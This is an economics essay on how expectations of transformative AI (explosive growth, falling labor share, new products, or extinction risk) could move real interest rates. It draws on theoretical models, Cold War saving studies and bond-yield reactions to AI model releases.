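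In the main example, a sudden jump in AI productivity raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it. Consumption therefore falls by 25 percent for the typical investor, mainly because AI replaces labor income. The gains go to people who own private AI companies, whose shares ordinary investors can't buy. (Chen also allows for extinction, which the numbers below leave out.)

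Chen uses the model to explain why AI shares are expensive. These shares rise when AI does well, which is also when the typical investor needs money, so they work as partial insurance. If the yearly chance of such a jump in AI is 1 percent, AI shares in the model trade at about 26 times their dividends and other shares at about 13 times.

We can calculate a safe interest rate from the paper's assumptions, though the paper doesn't report one. With risk aversion at 4, a 1 percent yearly chance of the jump lowers the safe rate by about 2.1 percentage points. If total output were the same but the typical investor received a full share of the extra output, the same chance would raise the rate by about 0.8 points.

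The changes in the safe rate are more informative than its level. Without any AI jump, these assumptions give a safe rate of about 12 percent. That is far too high, which shows that Chen did not choose them to match bond yields.

A larger boom can make the effect stronger. In another of Chen's examples, total consumption rises tenfold while the typical investor's consumption halves. A 0.5 percent yearly chance of this would lower the safe rate by about 7 percentage points. But if the government taxed away 30 percent of the AI owners' gains and gave the money to everyone else, the typical investor would be 3.5 times as rich as before, even if more than a quarter of the money were wasted. The same chance of a boom would then raise the safe rate by about half a percentage point. The prospect of such a tax could therefore affect interest rates more than the prospect of faster growth.

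Both models can produce a low safe rate, but they differ on the return investors require from AI shares. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors are richer in a boom, so they demand a higher return on shares that pay off in one. In Chen's model, a boom leaves investors poorer, so they accept a lower return on shares that pay off when they most need the money. High prices for AI shares fit Chen's model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that investors expect large profits.

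### If the gains are broad and nearly certain

Chow and colleagues can accept most of this. They point out that a risky change might raise or lower the real rate, because low-growth outcomes count for more than high-growth ones. But if a change raises consumption in at least one possible future and lowers it in none, expected marginal utility falls and the real rate has to rise.

The ten-year example strongly supports this reply. If the 20 percent chance that consumption halves is replaced with a 20 percent chance of ordinary 2 percent growth, the safe yield rises from 2.6 percent to about 18 percent, even though investors are still unsure whether the boom will come. Uncertainty about the size of a gain holds down rates much less than a chance of loss does.

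This holds in the basic model, where θ governs both risk and timing. It can fail with the preferences Wachter and Wachter use, as the slight fall at an elasticity of 2 shows, but near-certain growth would raise rates there too. The gains would also have to reach bondholders, which they do not in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*.

A real interest rate of about 3 percent is therefore hard to explain if investors are nearly sure that a large boom will come soon and benefit almost everyone. It is much easier to explain if they think a boom is likely but see a serious chance of ending up poorer. Anyone who inferred expected growth from the safe rate alone would wrongly conclude that these investors expected nothing unusual.

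Rates might also give little warning of a boom, because most of their increase could come after investors already consider the boom likely. In the ten-year example, the yield is 2.6 percent when investors think a boom is 80 percent likely. If good news then cut the chance of loss from 20 percent to 5 percent, the yield would jump to 14 percent.

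## Would the link survive a change in who earns and what money buys?

In the Ramsey rule, g is the consumption growth that savers expect for themselves. Researchers usually substitute national growth, which is reasonable when the two move together. In the modern data, wages made up most of national income, so a growing economy raised most families' pay. The split of income between rich and poor changed slowly, new kinds of products arrived gradually, and people mostly grew richer alongside their neighbors. The estimate that interest rates rise about half a point for each point of growth depends on all of these conditions, and AI could change any of them.

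### When output booms and wages fall

The economist Caleb Maresca studies the most direct threat to the link in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his model, growth reaches 11 percent but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As AI takes over human labor, income that workers used to earn goes to the owners of capital. Workers who live on wages and can't invest in risky assets such as shares expect to be poorer, so an extra dollar later is worth more to them than a dollar now. They save more in a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as the paper is quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Their savings can only go into safe assets, and the extra demand drives the safe interest rate down.

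The prospect of such AI also lowers bond yields slightly at every maturity. The drop is small even when Maresca assumes very fast adoption, so investors would see almost no sign of the boom in the bond market.

Inequality alone can't produce this result. If everyone had the same preferences, faced no risk and could borrow freely, every household would choose the same consumption growth whatever happened to its income. The interest rate would then depend only on total growth, as in the basic model.

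Suppose workers earn 60 and capital owners earn 40. Output grows by 11 percent a year for ten years, from 100 to 284, while labor's share of it drops from 60 to 10 percent. Workers' income falls to 28 and owners' income rises to 256. Owners would like to spend some of that future wealth now, and workers would like to save for leaner times, so workers lend to owners. With θ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, and counting only today and the year a decade from now, the ten-year rate depends on how much owners borrow:

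| Amount owners borrow today | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6.3% |
| 10 | −2.1% |
| 15 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 5.8% |
| 24 (as much as they want) | 12.1% |

Growth is 11 percent in every row. For the interest rate to reach the basic model's 12 percent, owners would have to borrow and spend an amount equal to 60 percent of their current income. If they borrow only 15 percent, the rate is 1 percent. They might stop there because lenders refuse to lend them more, or because they don't want to owe fixed sums when the boom is uncertain. The equity premium in Maresca's model is over 20 percent, which suggests that risk is a strong deterrent there.

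### A race to own AI

A year earlier, Maresca had reached the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI takes over all human labor on the day it arrives and that richer households end up controlling more of it. Household i's share of the AI labor is

share = (kᵢ / K)^λ ÷ the average of (k / K)^λ over all households

Here kᵢ is the household's capital on that day, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's wealth affects its share of AI labor. When λ is 0, every household gets an equal share. This reproduces the case that Chow and colleagues studied, apart from the risk of extinction. When λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labor. The total amount of labor is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less.

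The prize is very large because households in the model live forever and discount the future by only about 1 percent a year. With the paper's parameters, a lasting claim on one worker's wages is worth about 99 years of those wages. When λ is 1, having 1 percent more capital than other households is worth roughly a year's wages if AI arrives. At the model's starting point, that extra capital costs only about a tenth of a year's wages.

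Every household therefore wants to borrow to buy capital and nobody wants to lend, so the interest rate has to rise until households no longer want to borrow. The table shows first-year real interest rates under two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one from Cotra and one from the forecasting website Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast gives a higher probability of arrival in the next few years.

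| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

With the race, the prospect of 30 percent growth raises the one-year rate to 10 or 16 percent years before any boom, but without the race it barely affects the rate. The households all save more, so they consume less without any of them getting ahead. They initially save about 80 percent of output, whereas without the race their saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. Maresca calls the saving predictions extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. I would treat the interest rate predictions with the same caution, since they come from the same incentive to save.

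The two models differ mainly in who can buy capital. In the 2025 model, families that fear losing their wages buy capital and would borrow to buy more. In the 2026 model, these families cannot buy capital, so they buy safe assets, which pushes the interest rate down.

The rise in interest rates also depends on how the 2025 model treats bonds. Only capital earns a share of AI labor in the model, so households demand extra interest to hold bonds. If bonds earned a share too, this extra interest would disappear and the safe rate would roughly match the return on capital. Extra saving lowers that return, so the same race would lower interest rates instead of raising them.

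Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities." The half-point rise that Wachter and Wachter calculate falls between their results. To predict even the direction of the change, economists would need to know which households could buy AI assets and what those assets would entitle them to.

### Would rich investors or shared growth keep the link alive?

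Defenders of the argument from low rates can reply that richer people have more influence on market prices. A worker with a few thousand dollars in savings hardly affects bond prices, while the owners of large fortunes affect them a lot and would be among the winners from AI. Research on share prices gives this reply some support. *Luxury Goods and the Equity Premium* (Ait-Sahalia, Parker and Yogo, 2002) compared share returns with purchases of luxury goods. The risk aversion needed to explain the returns was less than a tenth of what national consumption data implied. The spending of the very rich therefore seems to matter a great deal for share prices.

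Safe bonds may be different, because rich investors who expect a boom can push up the safe rate only by selling the bonds they own or by borrowing. Once they have sold their bonds and reached their borrowing limits, the rate depends on the people who still want to hold safe assets. In the borrowing example, owners receive 90 percent of income after ten years, yet the rate is only 1 percent if they can borrow no more than 15. Giving rich investors more weight therefore doesn't make the basic model hold unless they can still sell bonds or borrow.

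A better reply is that growth of 30 percent a year would be hard to confine to a few people. The next table covers the worst case for the basic model, in which owners don't borrow and workers alone set the safe rate. It shows how far labor's share would have to fall over ten years from its starting 60 percent to leave workers no richer than today, and how far for the safe rate to be an ordinary 3 percent.

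| Yearly growth | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's | Labor share that leaves workers no richer | Labor share that gives a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.8 | 21% | 26% |
| 15% | 4.0 | 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 13.8 | 4% | 5% |

At 11 percent growth, the rate in Maresca's 2026 model, labor's share of income would have to fall by more than half for interest rates to look ordinary. At 30 percent growth, it would have to fall almost to zero. Even then, the government could restore the link between growth and interest rates with fairly small transfers. If workers earned no wages but received 10 percent of output in benefits, then after ten years of 30 percent growth they would be more than twice as rich as today, and the safe rate would be close to 10 percent.

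The forecasts available so far don't show such a collapse happening quickly. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Output needs to grow by only a third to make up for that loss, which takes just over two years at 15 percent, so workers as a group would soon earn more than before. But nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in this scenario, and the fear of joining them is a reason to save even if average pay rises.

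In the longer run, inequality depends on whether AI can do every essential task. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a case in which some of these tasks still need people. Workers move into those tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, and inequality eventually declines toward its earlier level. If AI can do everything, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent and inequality necessarily rises. Workers could still get richer in absolute terms. If the economy grows 30 percent a year, their income rises unless labor's share shrinks by more than 23 percent a year.

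The reply that growth would spread is a good answer to a model like Maresca's when growth is explosive, but it is much weaker for a boom of around 10 percent, because that could leave most workers worse off for a decade or more.

### When the money goes to people who save it

Interest rates could also fall without anyone becoming poorer, if AI shifts income toward people who save a lot. Richer households tend to spend a smaller part of each extra dollar. The Ramsey rule leaves out this effect because it assumes that rich and poor households increase their spending in the same proportion when their income rises permanently.

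Suppose capital owners save 40 cents of an extra dollar and workers save 10 cents. If labor's share of income fell by 15 points, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, national saving would rise by 4.5 percent of GDP at unchanged interest rates. If companies didn't want to invest that much more, rates would have to fall.

Caballero (2026) builds a model around this effect in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. High valuations of AI companies encourage investment, and capital owners must put off consumption to pay for it, so the real interest rate rises at first. As the AI capital comes into use, more income goes to its owners. They save much of it, so the interest rate gradually falls and the economy can sustain a larger capital stock. If the optimism lasts until the capital stock passes a threshold, the economy settles in a state with more capital, higher wages and a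 lower real rate than before. If share prices crash before then, the economy returns to its original state.

Real rates could therefore rise during an AI boom without staying high. The yield on a 30-year bond would reflect both phases, so it might move less than a short-term rate in either direction.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, emphasize weak demand. Automation raises what the economy could produce but reduces workers' share of income. Workers spend most of what they earn, so total spending may fall short of what firms can produce, which lowers the natural rate. A central bank can turn the resulting slump into a boom by cutting its policy rate, unless the natural rate has fallen so far that the policy rate would have to go below zero.

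The rise in inequality that Rachel discusses was a mild version of this shift, but it was gradual and happened as growth slowed. The coefficient in a regression of interest rates on growth would therefore include some of inequality's effect, making it too high for a boom that raised both growth and inequality.

### New things to buy

The basic model also assumes that people get less from each extra dollar as they get richer. This is plausible if they can only buy more of the same goods, but much less so if there are new things to buy. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a medieval kingdom whose only consumption good is horses. Its people would soon have all the horses they could use, and no number of horses would give them what a middle-class American has today.

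Trammell assumes that people divide their spending evenly among all available products. The value of an extra dollar then depends on consumption per product. If consumption and the number of products both double, people are twice as rich, but an extra dollar is worth as much to them as before. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + θ(g − n)

Here n is the growth rate of the product range, counting only new products that people couldn't replace with more of the old ones. A smartphone would count in the horse kingdom, but a loaf of bread twice the usual size would not count today.

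We can't separate θ from n using interest rates and growth alone. Suppose past growth was 2 percent, the real rate was 3 percent and ρ was 1 percent. Each row of the next table fits these figures exactly. The last three columns show the real rate if growth rises to 30 percent.

| Past growth of product range | θ | Range grows as slowly as before | Range speeds up in proportion to consumption | Range grows 29% a year |
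|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 31% | 31% | 2% |
| 1% | 2 | 59% | 31% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 4 | 115% | 31% | 5% |

The coefficient from past data works only if the arrival of new products speeds up exactly in proportion to consumption growth. If AI mostly makes existing goods cheaper, interest rates could rise by more than the standard example implies. If AI mostly invents things people have never been able to buy, such as cures for ageing, people would have good reason to save for them, and interest rates could stay at ordinary levels however rich people expected to be.

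Other evidence could help estimate n. People seem to be much more averse to risk than to uneven consumption over time, although one parameter governs both in the basic model. Trammell points out that a growing product range would produce this gap. If people's attitude to risk showed that θ was 4, for example, the product range must have been growing by 1.5 percent a year, so the middle column of figures would no longer be the only guide. He doesn't claim that new products are the main cause of the gap, since habits and social comparison could also explain it.

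Scanlon's *New goods and asset prices* (2019) similarly finds that growth in the number of product groups gives people a stronger reason to save and lowers the risk-free rate. In a 2023 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell argues that saving can stay high even if people gain little from more of the same goods, because they expect better uses for their money later.

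Nicholas Decker goes further in a passage from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), arguing that if goods improved greatly while their prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future, so people would save more and interest rates might fall as AGI approached. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from better quality alone. If a better television is worth the same as two old ones, the improvement is equivalent to having more televisions. An extra dollar then becomes more valuable only if θ is below 1, and less valuable if θ is above 1. In Trammell's formula, the rate falls below ρ only when the range of products grows faster than consumption.

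### Keeping up with the neighbors

People may also care about how their spending compares with other people's, as they do in a 1994 model by the economist Jordi Galí that Trammell mentions. Someone whose income alone tripled might have little use for another dollar. But if everyone else's income tripled too, that person would still be competing for the same houses and social position.

The effect on interest rates depends on how people compare their own spending with the average. If they care only about the gap in dollars, growth that everyone shares leaves the gap unchanged, so an extra dollar keeps its value and the real rate stays at ρ, even with 30 percent growth. If they care about the ratio instead, an extra dollar buys less standing as everyone gets richer. When average spending doubles, it takes twice as much money to move 1 percent ahead. The real rate is then r = ρ + g, whatever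 the value of θ, so with ρ at 1 percent, 30 percent growth gives a rate of 31 percent.

The ratio seems more realistic for a large boom, because being $1,000 ahead of the neighbors means little when everyone spends a million. The evidence on ordinary growth also counts against the pure dollar-gap version, which implies a growth coefficient of zero, while the regressions by Chow and colleagues gave about 0.5. But a mixture of motives could produce that figure, and the mixture might change as people got richer.

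Social comparison weakens the argument from low rates more when growth is unequal. Suppose a worker's consumption doubles over ten years while the average quadruples, with θ at 2. If she cares only about her own consumption, an extra dollar in ten years will be worth a quarter as much to her as it is today, so she will lend only at a real rate of about 15 percent. If she cares only about the ratio of her consumption to the average, she will have half the average and want to catch up. An extra dollar will then be worth exactly as much to her as it is today, so she will lend at 1 percent. Growth can therefore reach nearly everyone, as the reply about spreading requires, while many savers still accept a low rate.

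### What past data could have revealed

Each of these changes would alter the relationship between growth and interest rates, but some would have been easier to anticipate from past data than others.

| Mechanism | Direction for safe real rates | Could historical data have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose income and can buy only safe assets | Down, possibly to near zero | Hardly, because modern data contain no boom in which labor's share collapsed |
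| Households race to own AI | Up, even for one-year loans | No, because wealth at a single moment never decided who would receive most future wages |
| Income shifts to people who save more | Up while companies build AI capital, then down | Partly, from the slow rise in inequality since about 1980 |
| AI creates new kinds of products | Lower than the same growth would give without them | Only for the past pace of new products, which the coefficient already includes |
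| People compare spending as a ratio, and growth is shared | Up one point per point of growth | Partly, but θ = 1 in the basic model would look identical |
| People compare dollar gaps, and growth is shared | No change | Yes, and the positive coefficients count against the pure version |
| People compare spending, and most fall behind the average | Lower than under shared growth, possibly unchanged | Hardly, because past gaps between typical and average growth were small |

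## Does past behaviour show how extinction risk would move interest rates?

Falling wages, new products and comparisons with neighbors could all weaken the link between growth and interest rates, but they don't matter to people who expect extinction. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction risk would still raise the real rate in models where new goods or social comparison cancel the effect of growth. Their argument about extinction is therefore stronger in theory than their argument about growth, but it has far less evidence behind it. When they reviewed the literature for their January 2023 essay, they found essentially no studies of how real interest rates respond to existential risk.

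### Why extinction risk works like impatience

In an example from Chow and colleagues, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will die within a year, and a woman who survives will have the same income next year as now. She would want to borrow at any real interest rate below 100 percent. At 100 percent, she repays $20 on a $10 loan if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't, so her expected repayment is $10. Lenders face the same odds, so they won't accept a lower rate.

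More generally, if s is the chance that humanity survives the year and ρ₀ is impatience alone, the exact form of the Ramsey rule is

1 + r = (1 + ρ₀)(1 + g)^θ / s

A 1 percent chance of extinction lowers s to 0.99, and dividing by 0.99 adds about one percentage point to the real rate, just as an extra point of impatience would. This effect barely depends on θ, so economists can estimate it without knowing how people value extra money when they are 14 times richer.

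A long-term bond's yield spreads the total risk over many years, so a 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year yield, and a 50 percent chance adds about 2.3 points. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. If bond investors agreed and expected any such outcome within 30 years, yields would rise by about a third of a percentage point, which population ageing or a change in risk premiums could easily hide.

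The nonlinear model in the January 2023 essay shows the effect of a much larger risk. Its baseline forecast implies a roughly 63 percent chance of transformative AI over 30 years. If such AI were certain to cause extinction, the model's 30-year real rate would be 6.3 percent, compared with 5.8 percent if it were certain to cause a boom. The two rates are close because, with θ at 1, an extra dollar is worth very little after several years of 30 percent growth and nothing after extinction.

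### Disasters that leave survivors

Economists studied how catastrophes affect asset prices long before they considered AI, but the catastrophes they studied left most people alive. Rietz (1988), in *The equity risk premium*, tried to explain why shares had returned so much more than safe assets by adding an unlikely third state, similar to a depression, to a standard model of the economy. Because a crash is possible, investors in this model demand a high return on shares and accept a low return on safe assets.

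Barro (2005), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, used the two world wars and the Great Depression to estimate the chance of a disaster at 1.5 to 2 percent a year, with falls in GDP per head of between 15 and 64 percent. He suggested that such risks might explain why expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars. The Second World War is a doubtful example, because the Federal Reserve was holding down Treasury yields.

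The risk of a disaster lowers the safe rate because a safe bond would still pay the survivors when they are poor. The table shows, in percentage points, how a 1 percent yearly chance of each event changes the one-year safe rate in the basic model.

| Event | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Everyone's consumption falls by a quarter | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
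| Everyone's consumption halves | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.8 |

So "AI risk" could push interest rates either way. With θ at 2, a yearly chance of 1 in 300 that consumption halves would cancel the effect of a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, so investors who feared both might pay ordinary prices for bonds. This assumes the government keeps repaying its debt through the disaster. If it repaid only a quarter of what it owed, the prospect of halved consumption would no longer lower the yield.

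Share prices could in principle help to separate fear of extinction from fear of disasters with survivors. Chow and colleagues note that extinction would wipe out shares and bonds alike, so it can't explain the equity premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of bonds. A growing fear of disasters with survivors would widen that premium, while a growing fear of extinction would raise the required return on both assets by about the same amount.

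### One person's death and everyone's

Chow and colleagues judge that the best available evidence comes from people who learn something about their own life expectancy. They draw on two studies from Malawi, a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, and a US survey.

AIDS treatment reached some parts of Malawi earlier than others. Chow and colleagues report that Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler (2018) used these differences in timing and found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Treatment also keeps people well enough to work, so part of the extra saving may have come from higher incomes.

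Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by changing only people's beliefs. They gave more accurate information to Malawians who were too pessimistic about their own survival, and these people then invested more in farming and livestock. Of the four designs, this one best isolates the effect of beliefs, since nobody's health or income had changed when they received the news. But the investments were in family farms, which children could inherit.

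Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) compared carriers of the gene who learned their status at different times. Those who learned early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. An education can't pass to heirs, so in this respect investing in one resembles saving under a threat of extinction. The result is weaker evidence about lending, because a student who leaves college stops paying tuition and can start earning, and might have more money in the bank than if she had stayed.

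In the US survey data, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved a smaller share of their income. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and social background. It does not establish that pessimism reduced saving, because poor health could both make people expect to die sooner and leave them with less to save.

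Together, these studies suggest that people probably invest less in a future they don't expect to see. Extinction differs from an individual's death in three ways, the first being that it leaves no heirs. Many people save partly for their children, so they reduce their saving less when they expect to die sooner. Extinction would remove that motive too, so studies of individual mortality risk may understate its effect on saving.

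Insurance also affects how the risk of death changes saving. Someone with a 1 percent yearly chance of dying can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. The insurer keeps the money of customers who die, so it can offer her a return about one percentage point above the interest rate. That extra return makes up for the risk that she will die before spending her savings, so she has no reason to save less. No insurer could offer the same protection against extinction, because there would be no survivors to receive the money.

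The third difference is that extinction risk affects lenders as well as borrowers. When one farmer saves less, other people's savings are still available, so the market interest rate doesn't move. A bank that lends to her can claim repayment from her estate. If everyone might die together, lenders have as much reason as borrowers to prefer money now, and the rate has to rise. Studies of individuals therefore test whether mortality affects saving, but they can't measure how far interest rates would move. Chow and colleagues concede that lower saving by individuals need not raise rates across an economy.

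### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The Cold War is a closer parallel, since a nuclear war would have threatened savers, heirs and lenders at once. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that 52 percent of Americans told Gallup at the end of 1983 that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50 percent or higher, a share that fell to 29 percent by 1989. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent, equated such a war with extinction, and acted on both beliefs would have wanted about 7 extra percentage points of annual interest on a ten-year bond.

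Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat of war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption. He tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat, such as opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, to a standard equation for the postwar US saving rate. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the clock closer to midnight when the danger seems greater.

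Russett and Slemrod looked at individuals instead, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Respondents who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These differences remained after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. In *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, Russett and colleagues (1994) returned to national data with a longer series of polls and found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

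Chow and colleagues described this research in contradictory ways. In the January 2023 essay, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less. In the November 2023 paper, they wrote that a higher perceived risk went with a higher savings rate, both in the 1990 survey and over the Cold War. The abstracts of the original studies show that the essay was right. The mistake works against the paper's argument, because higher saving would tend to lower interest rates.

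With the sign corrected, the Cold War studies support the first step of the theory, though not strongly. National saving has many causes, and US households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, even though fear of war had fallen. Real interest rates were also lower in 1989, as the theory predicts, but they had been high in 1983 largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. The studies measured saving, not interest rates.

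It is also unclear what the respondents feared. Chow and colleagues point out that even a full-scale nuclear war might not kill everyone. People who expected to survive in poverty, with their savings intact, should have saved more as a precaution. The respondents saved less, which suggests they expected either to die or to find their savings worthless. Either expectation would make investors demand higher yields on government bonds, but only the expectation of death resembles an expectation of extinction.

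### The Cuban missile crisis

For two weeks in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) studies daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico during the crisis. It quotes an estimate that US shares fell about 7 percent and recovered most of the loss before the Soviet Union backed down. Shares fell less on the day after President Kennedy's television address than on some days earlier that year.

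Burdekin and Siklos found a clearer effect in the worst 1 percent of daily returns, where rising US uncertainty significantly lowered returns in all three countries. They still conclude that investors thought a nuclear exchange was very unlikely. Investors may have known too little. Newspapers had emphasized diplomacy until the day of Kennedy's speech, and even US intelligence believed there were 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were 43,000.

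Share prices may fall only slightly even when the danger is serious. A 1 percentage point increase in the chance of annihilation might lower them by about 1 percent, which is hard to tell from an ordinary bad day. Yet even an increase of this size would make the crisis one of the worst events in American history, according to a commentary on Econlib (2017).

David Finer's 2021 study used intelligence assessments that were secret at the time to compare companies whose headquarters were more or less exposed to the missiles. Chow and colleagues report that shares in the more exposed companies fell further. This is evidence that investors can price a nuclear threat, but that threat was the destruction of particular cities. Extinction would have made every company worthless, wherever its headquarters were.

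Burdekin and Siklos cite a 2017 study by Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang, who found that fertility rose in states closer to Cuba nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, by nearly 0.2 children per thousand women in Florida. Raschky and Wang interpret this as a sign that people discount the future more heavily when they might soon die, which would be a rise in ρ. But couples may also have just wanted comfort, and the size of any effect on interest rates can't be estimated from birth records.

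### A bet nobody can collect

Prices might react weakly to extinction risk even if investors took it seriously. An investor who expects IBM to cut its dividends can sell IBM shares and buy something else, and the sale pushes the price toward its correct level. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education raises the question of what an investor who expects nuclear war should buy instead. Cash, bonds and gold would be as useless as shares if the investor died.

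In March 2022 Peter Berezin, a strategist at BCA Research, put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war in the coming year at 10 percent and advised clients to stay in shares anyway. As Buiter (2022) explains, Berezin reasoned that such a war would destroy the value of every other asset too, so investors might as well own whatever would gain if it didn't happen. In a version republished by Daily Maverick, Buiter agrees that nobody can hedge against an apocalypse.

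A contract that paid a million dollars upon human extinction would be worthless to its buyer, however likely extinction was, because the buyer would not be alive to collect. Betting on higher interest rates is a little better, because the bet pays if other investors become frightened while everyone is still alive. But Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the market might never correct itself if extinction came overnight.

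The reliable way to profit from a correct forecast of extinction is to spend the money beforehand. Chow and colleagues rightly say that this works even if other investors never come to share the forecast. But it limits how far a few well-informed people can move interest rates. A fund that spots a mispriced share can trade with borrowed billions until the price changes, whereas a fund manager who foresees extinction can only consume more or give more away, and even a very rich person's spending is tiny compared with the world's saving. Interest rates would reflect the risk only if savers with a large share of the world's wealth believed in it and acted on it.

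Ordinary savers have little reason to respond to small risks. A household planning 40 years of spending, with θ at 1 and both impatience and the real interest rate at 1 percent, would spend the same amount every year if there were no extinction risk. A 1 percent yearly risk should make it spend 19 percent more now and less later, but the benefit would only equal that of spending 0.7 percent more every year. Many households would not bother to adjust, or could not borrow enough. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, adjusting would be worth as much as spending 61 percent more every year, so ignoring the risk would be a serious mistake.

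Some large bondholders have no reason to respond to extinction risk. A pension fund that owes pensions in 2050 will have to pay them only if its members are alive then, and it will need the same assets to do so however likely extinction is. Its demand for bonds therefore won't fall unless workers or employers contribute less.

### Does theory need the data?

No historical sample can contain human extinction, since nobody would be left to record it. This is the most extreme form of the peso problem, because researchers can't check after the event whether investors had priced it correctly. If the true risk had been 1 percent a year since 1950, humanity would still have had about a 47 percent chance of reaching 2025. Real interest rates might have been a percentage point higher because of that risk, and economists would probably have attributed the difference to impatience. To separate the effect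 of extinction risk from that of impatience, they would need an independent measure of how the risk had changed. Chow and colleagues identify the lack of such a measure as the main obstacle to research.

The prediction therefore rests mostly on theory, which is better suited to predicting the effect of extinction risk than the effect of growth. Few assumptions about people's preferences are needed to conclude that a chance of death raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues find that it does so in models with a single representative household, with limits on borrowing, and with overlapping generations. The risk discourages saving because people can enjoy saved money only if the world survives, whereas they can enjoy money spent today either way. Someone who saved as before, reasoning that savings matter only if the world survives, would save too much by her own standards.

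The predicted size of the effect is less certain. A one-for-one rise in real rates with extinction risk assumes that consumption doesn't change, an assumption Chow and colleagues make for simplicity. A frightened society could consume more by investing less and letting its factories and houses wear out. Short-term real rates would then stay close to the return on existing capital and rise only as capital became scarce, which could take many years. People might instead consume less now to pay for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. An extra dollar today would then be worth more to them, so interest rates would rise more than one for one with whatever risk remained.

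In theory, long-term real rates near 3 percent would be very hard to explain if most savers believed there was a 10 percent chance of extinction every year and no prospect of surviving into a poorer future. Smaller fears are harder to infer from rates. With growth of 2 percent and θ at 1, a 30-year real rate of 2.75 percent leaves 0.75 percentage points for impatience and extinction risk together. The chance of extinction that investors see within 30 years could then be anywhere from zero, if all of that is impatience, to 20 percent, if all of it is extinction risk.

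## What have bond prices shown since 2022?

A 30-year real rate of 2.75 percent is consistent with many combinations of expected growth, fear and impatience, so we can learn little about AI from its level. We can learn more from its movements if we know what news investors were getting at the time. If yields regularly change when an AI company releases a better model, investors probably think AI matters for the whole economy and not just for technology companies.

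Andrews and Farboodi tested this in a paper they last revised in July 2026. They studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major new model. On average, long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and remained lower about six weeks later. Inflation-linked yields fell too. In the basic model, yields should instead rise if better AI makes people expect faster growth or fear extinction.

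### Could the falls be chance?

Bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check whether the falls were unusual. A computer picks random trading days as fake releases, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year (one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025). It measures how yields changed around the fake releases, then repeats the exercise 5,000 times. If yields fell more around the real releases than around nearly all the fake ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test's p-value is the probability of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect.

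This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, but a lab may hurry its release to answer a rival's. A time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping the real dates and sliding the record of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It needs many months of data after each release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out the last eight releases.

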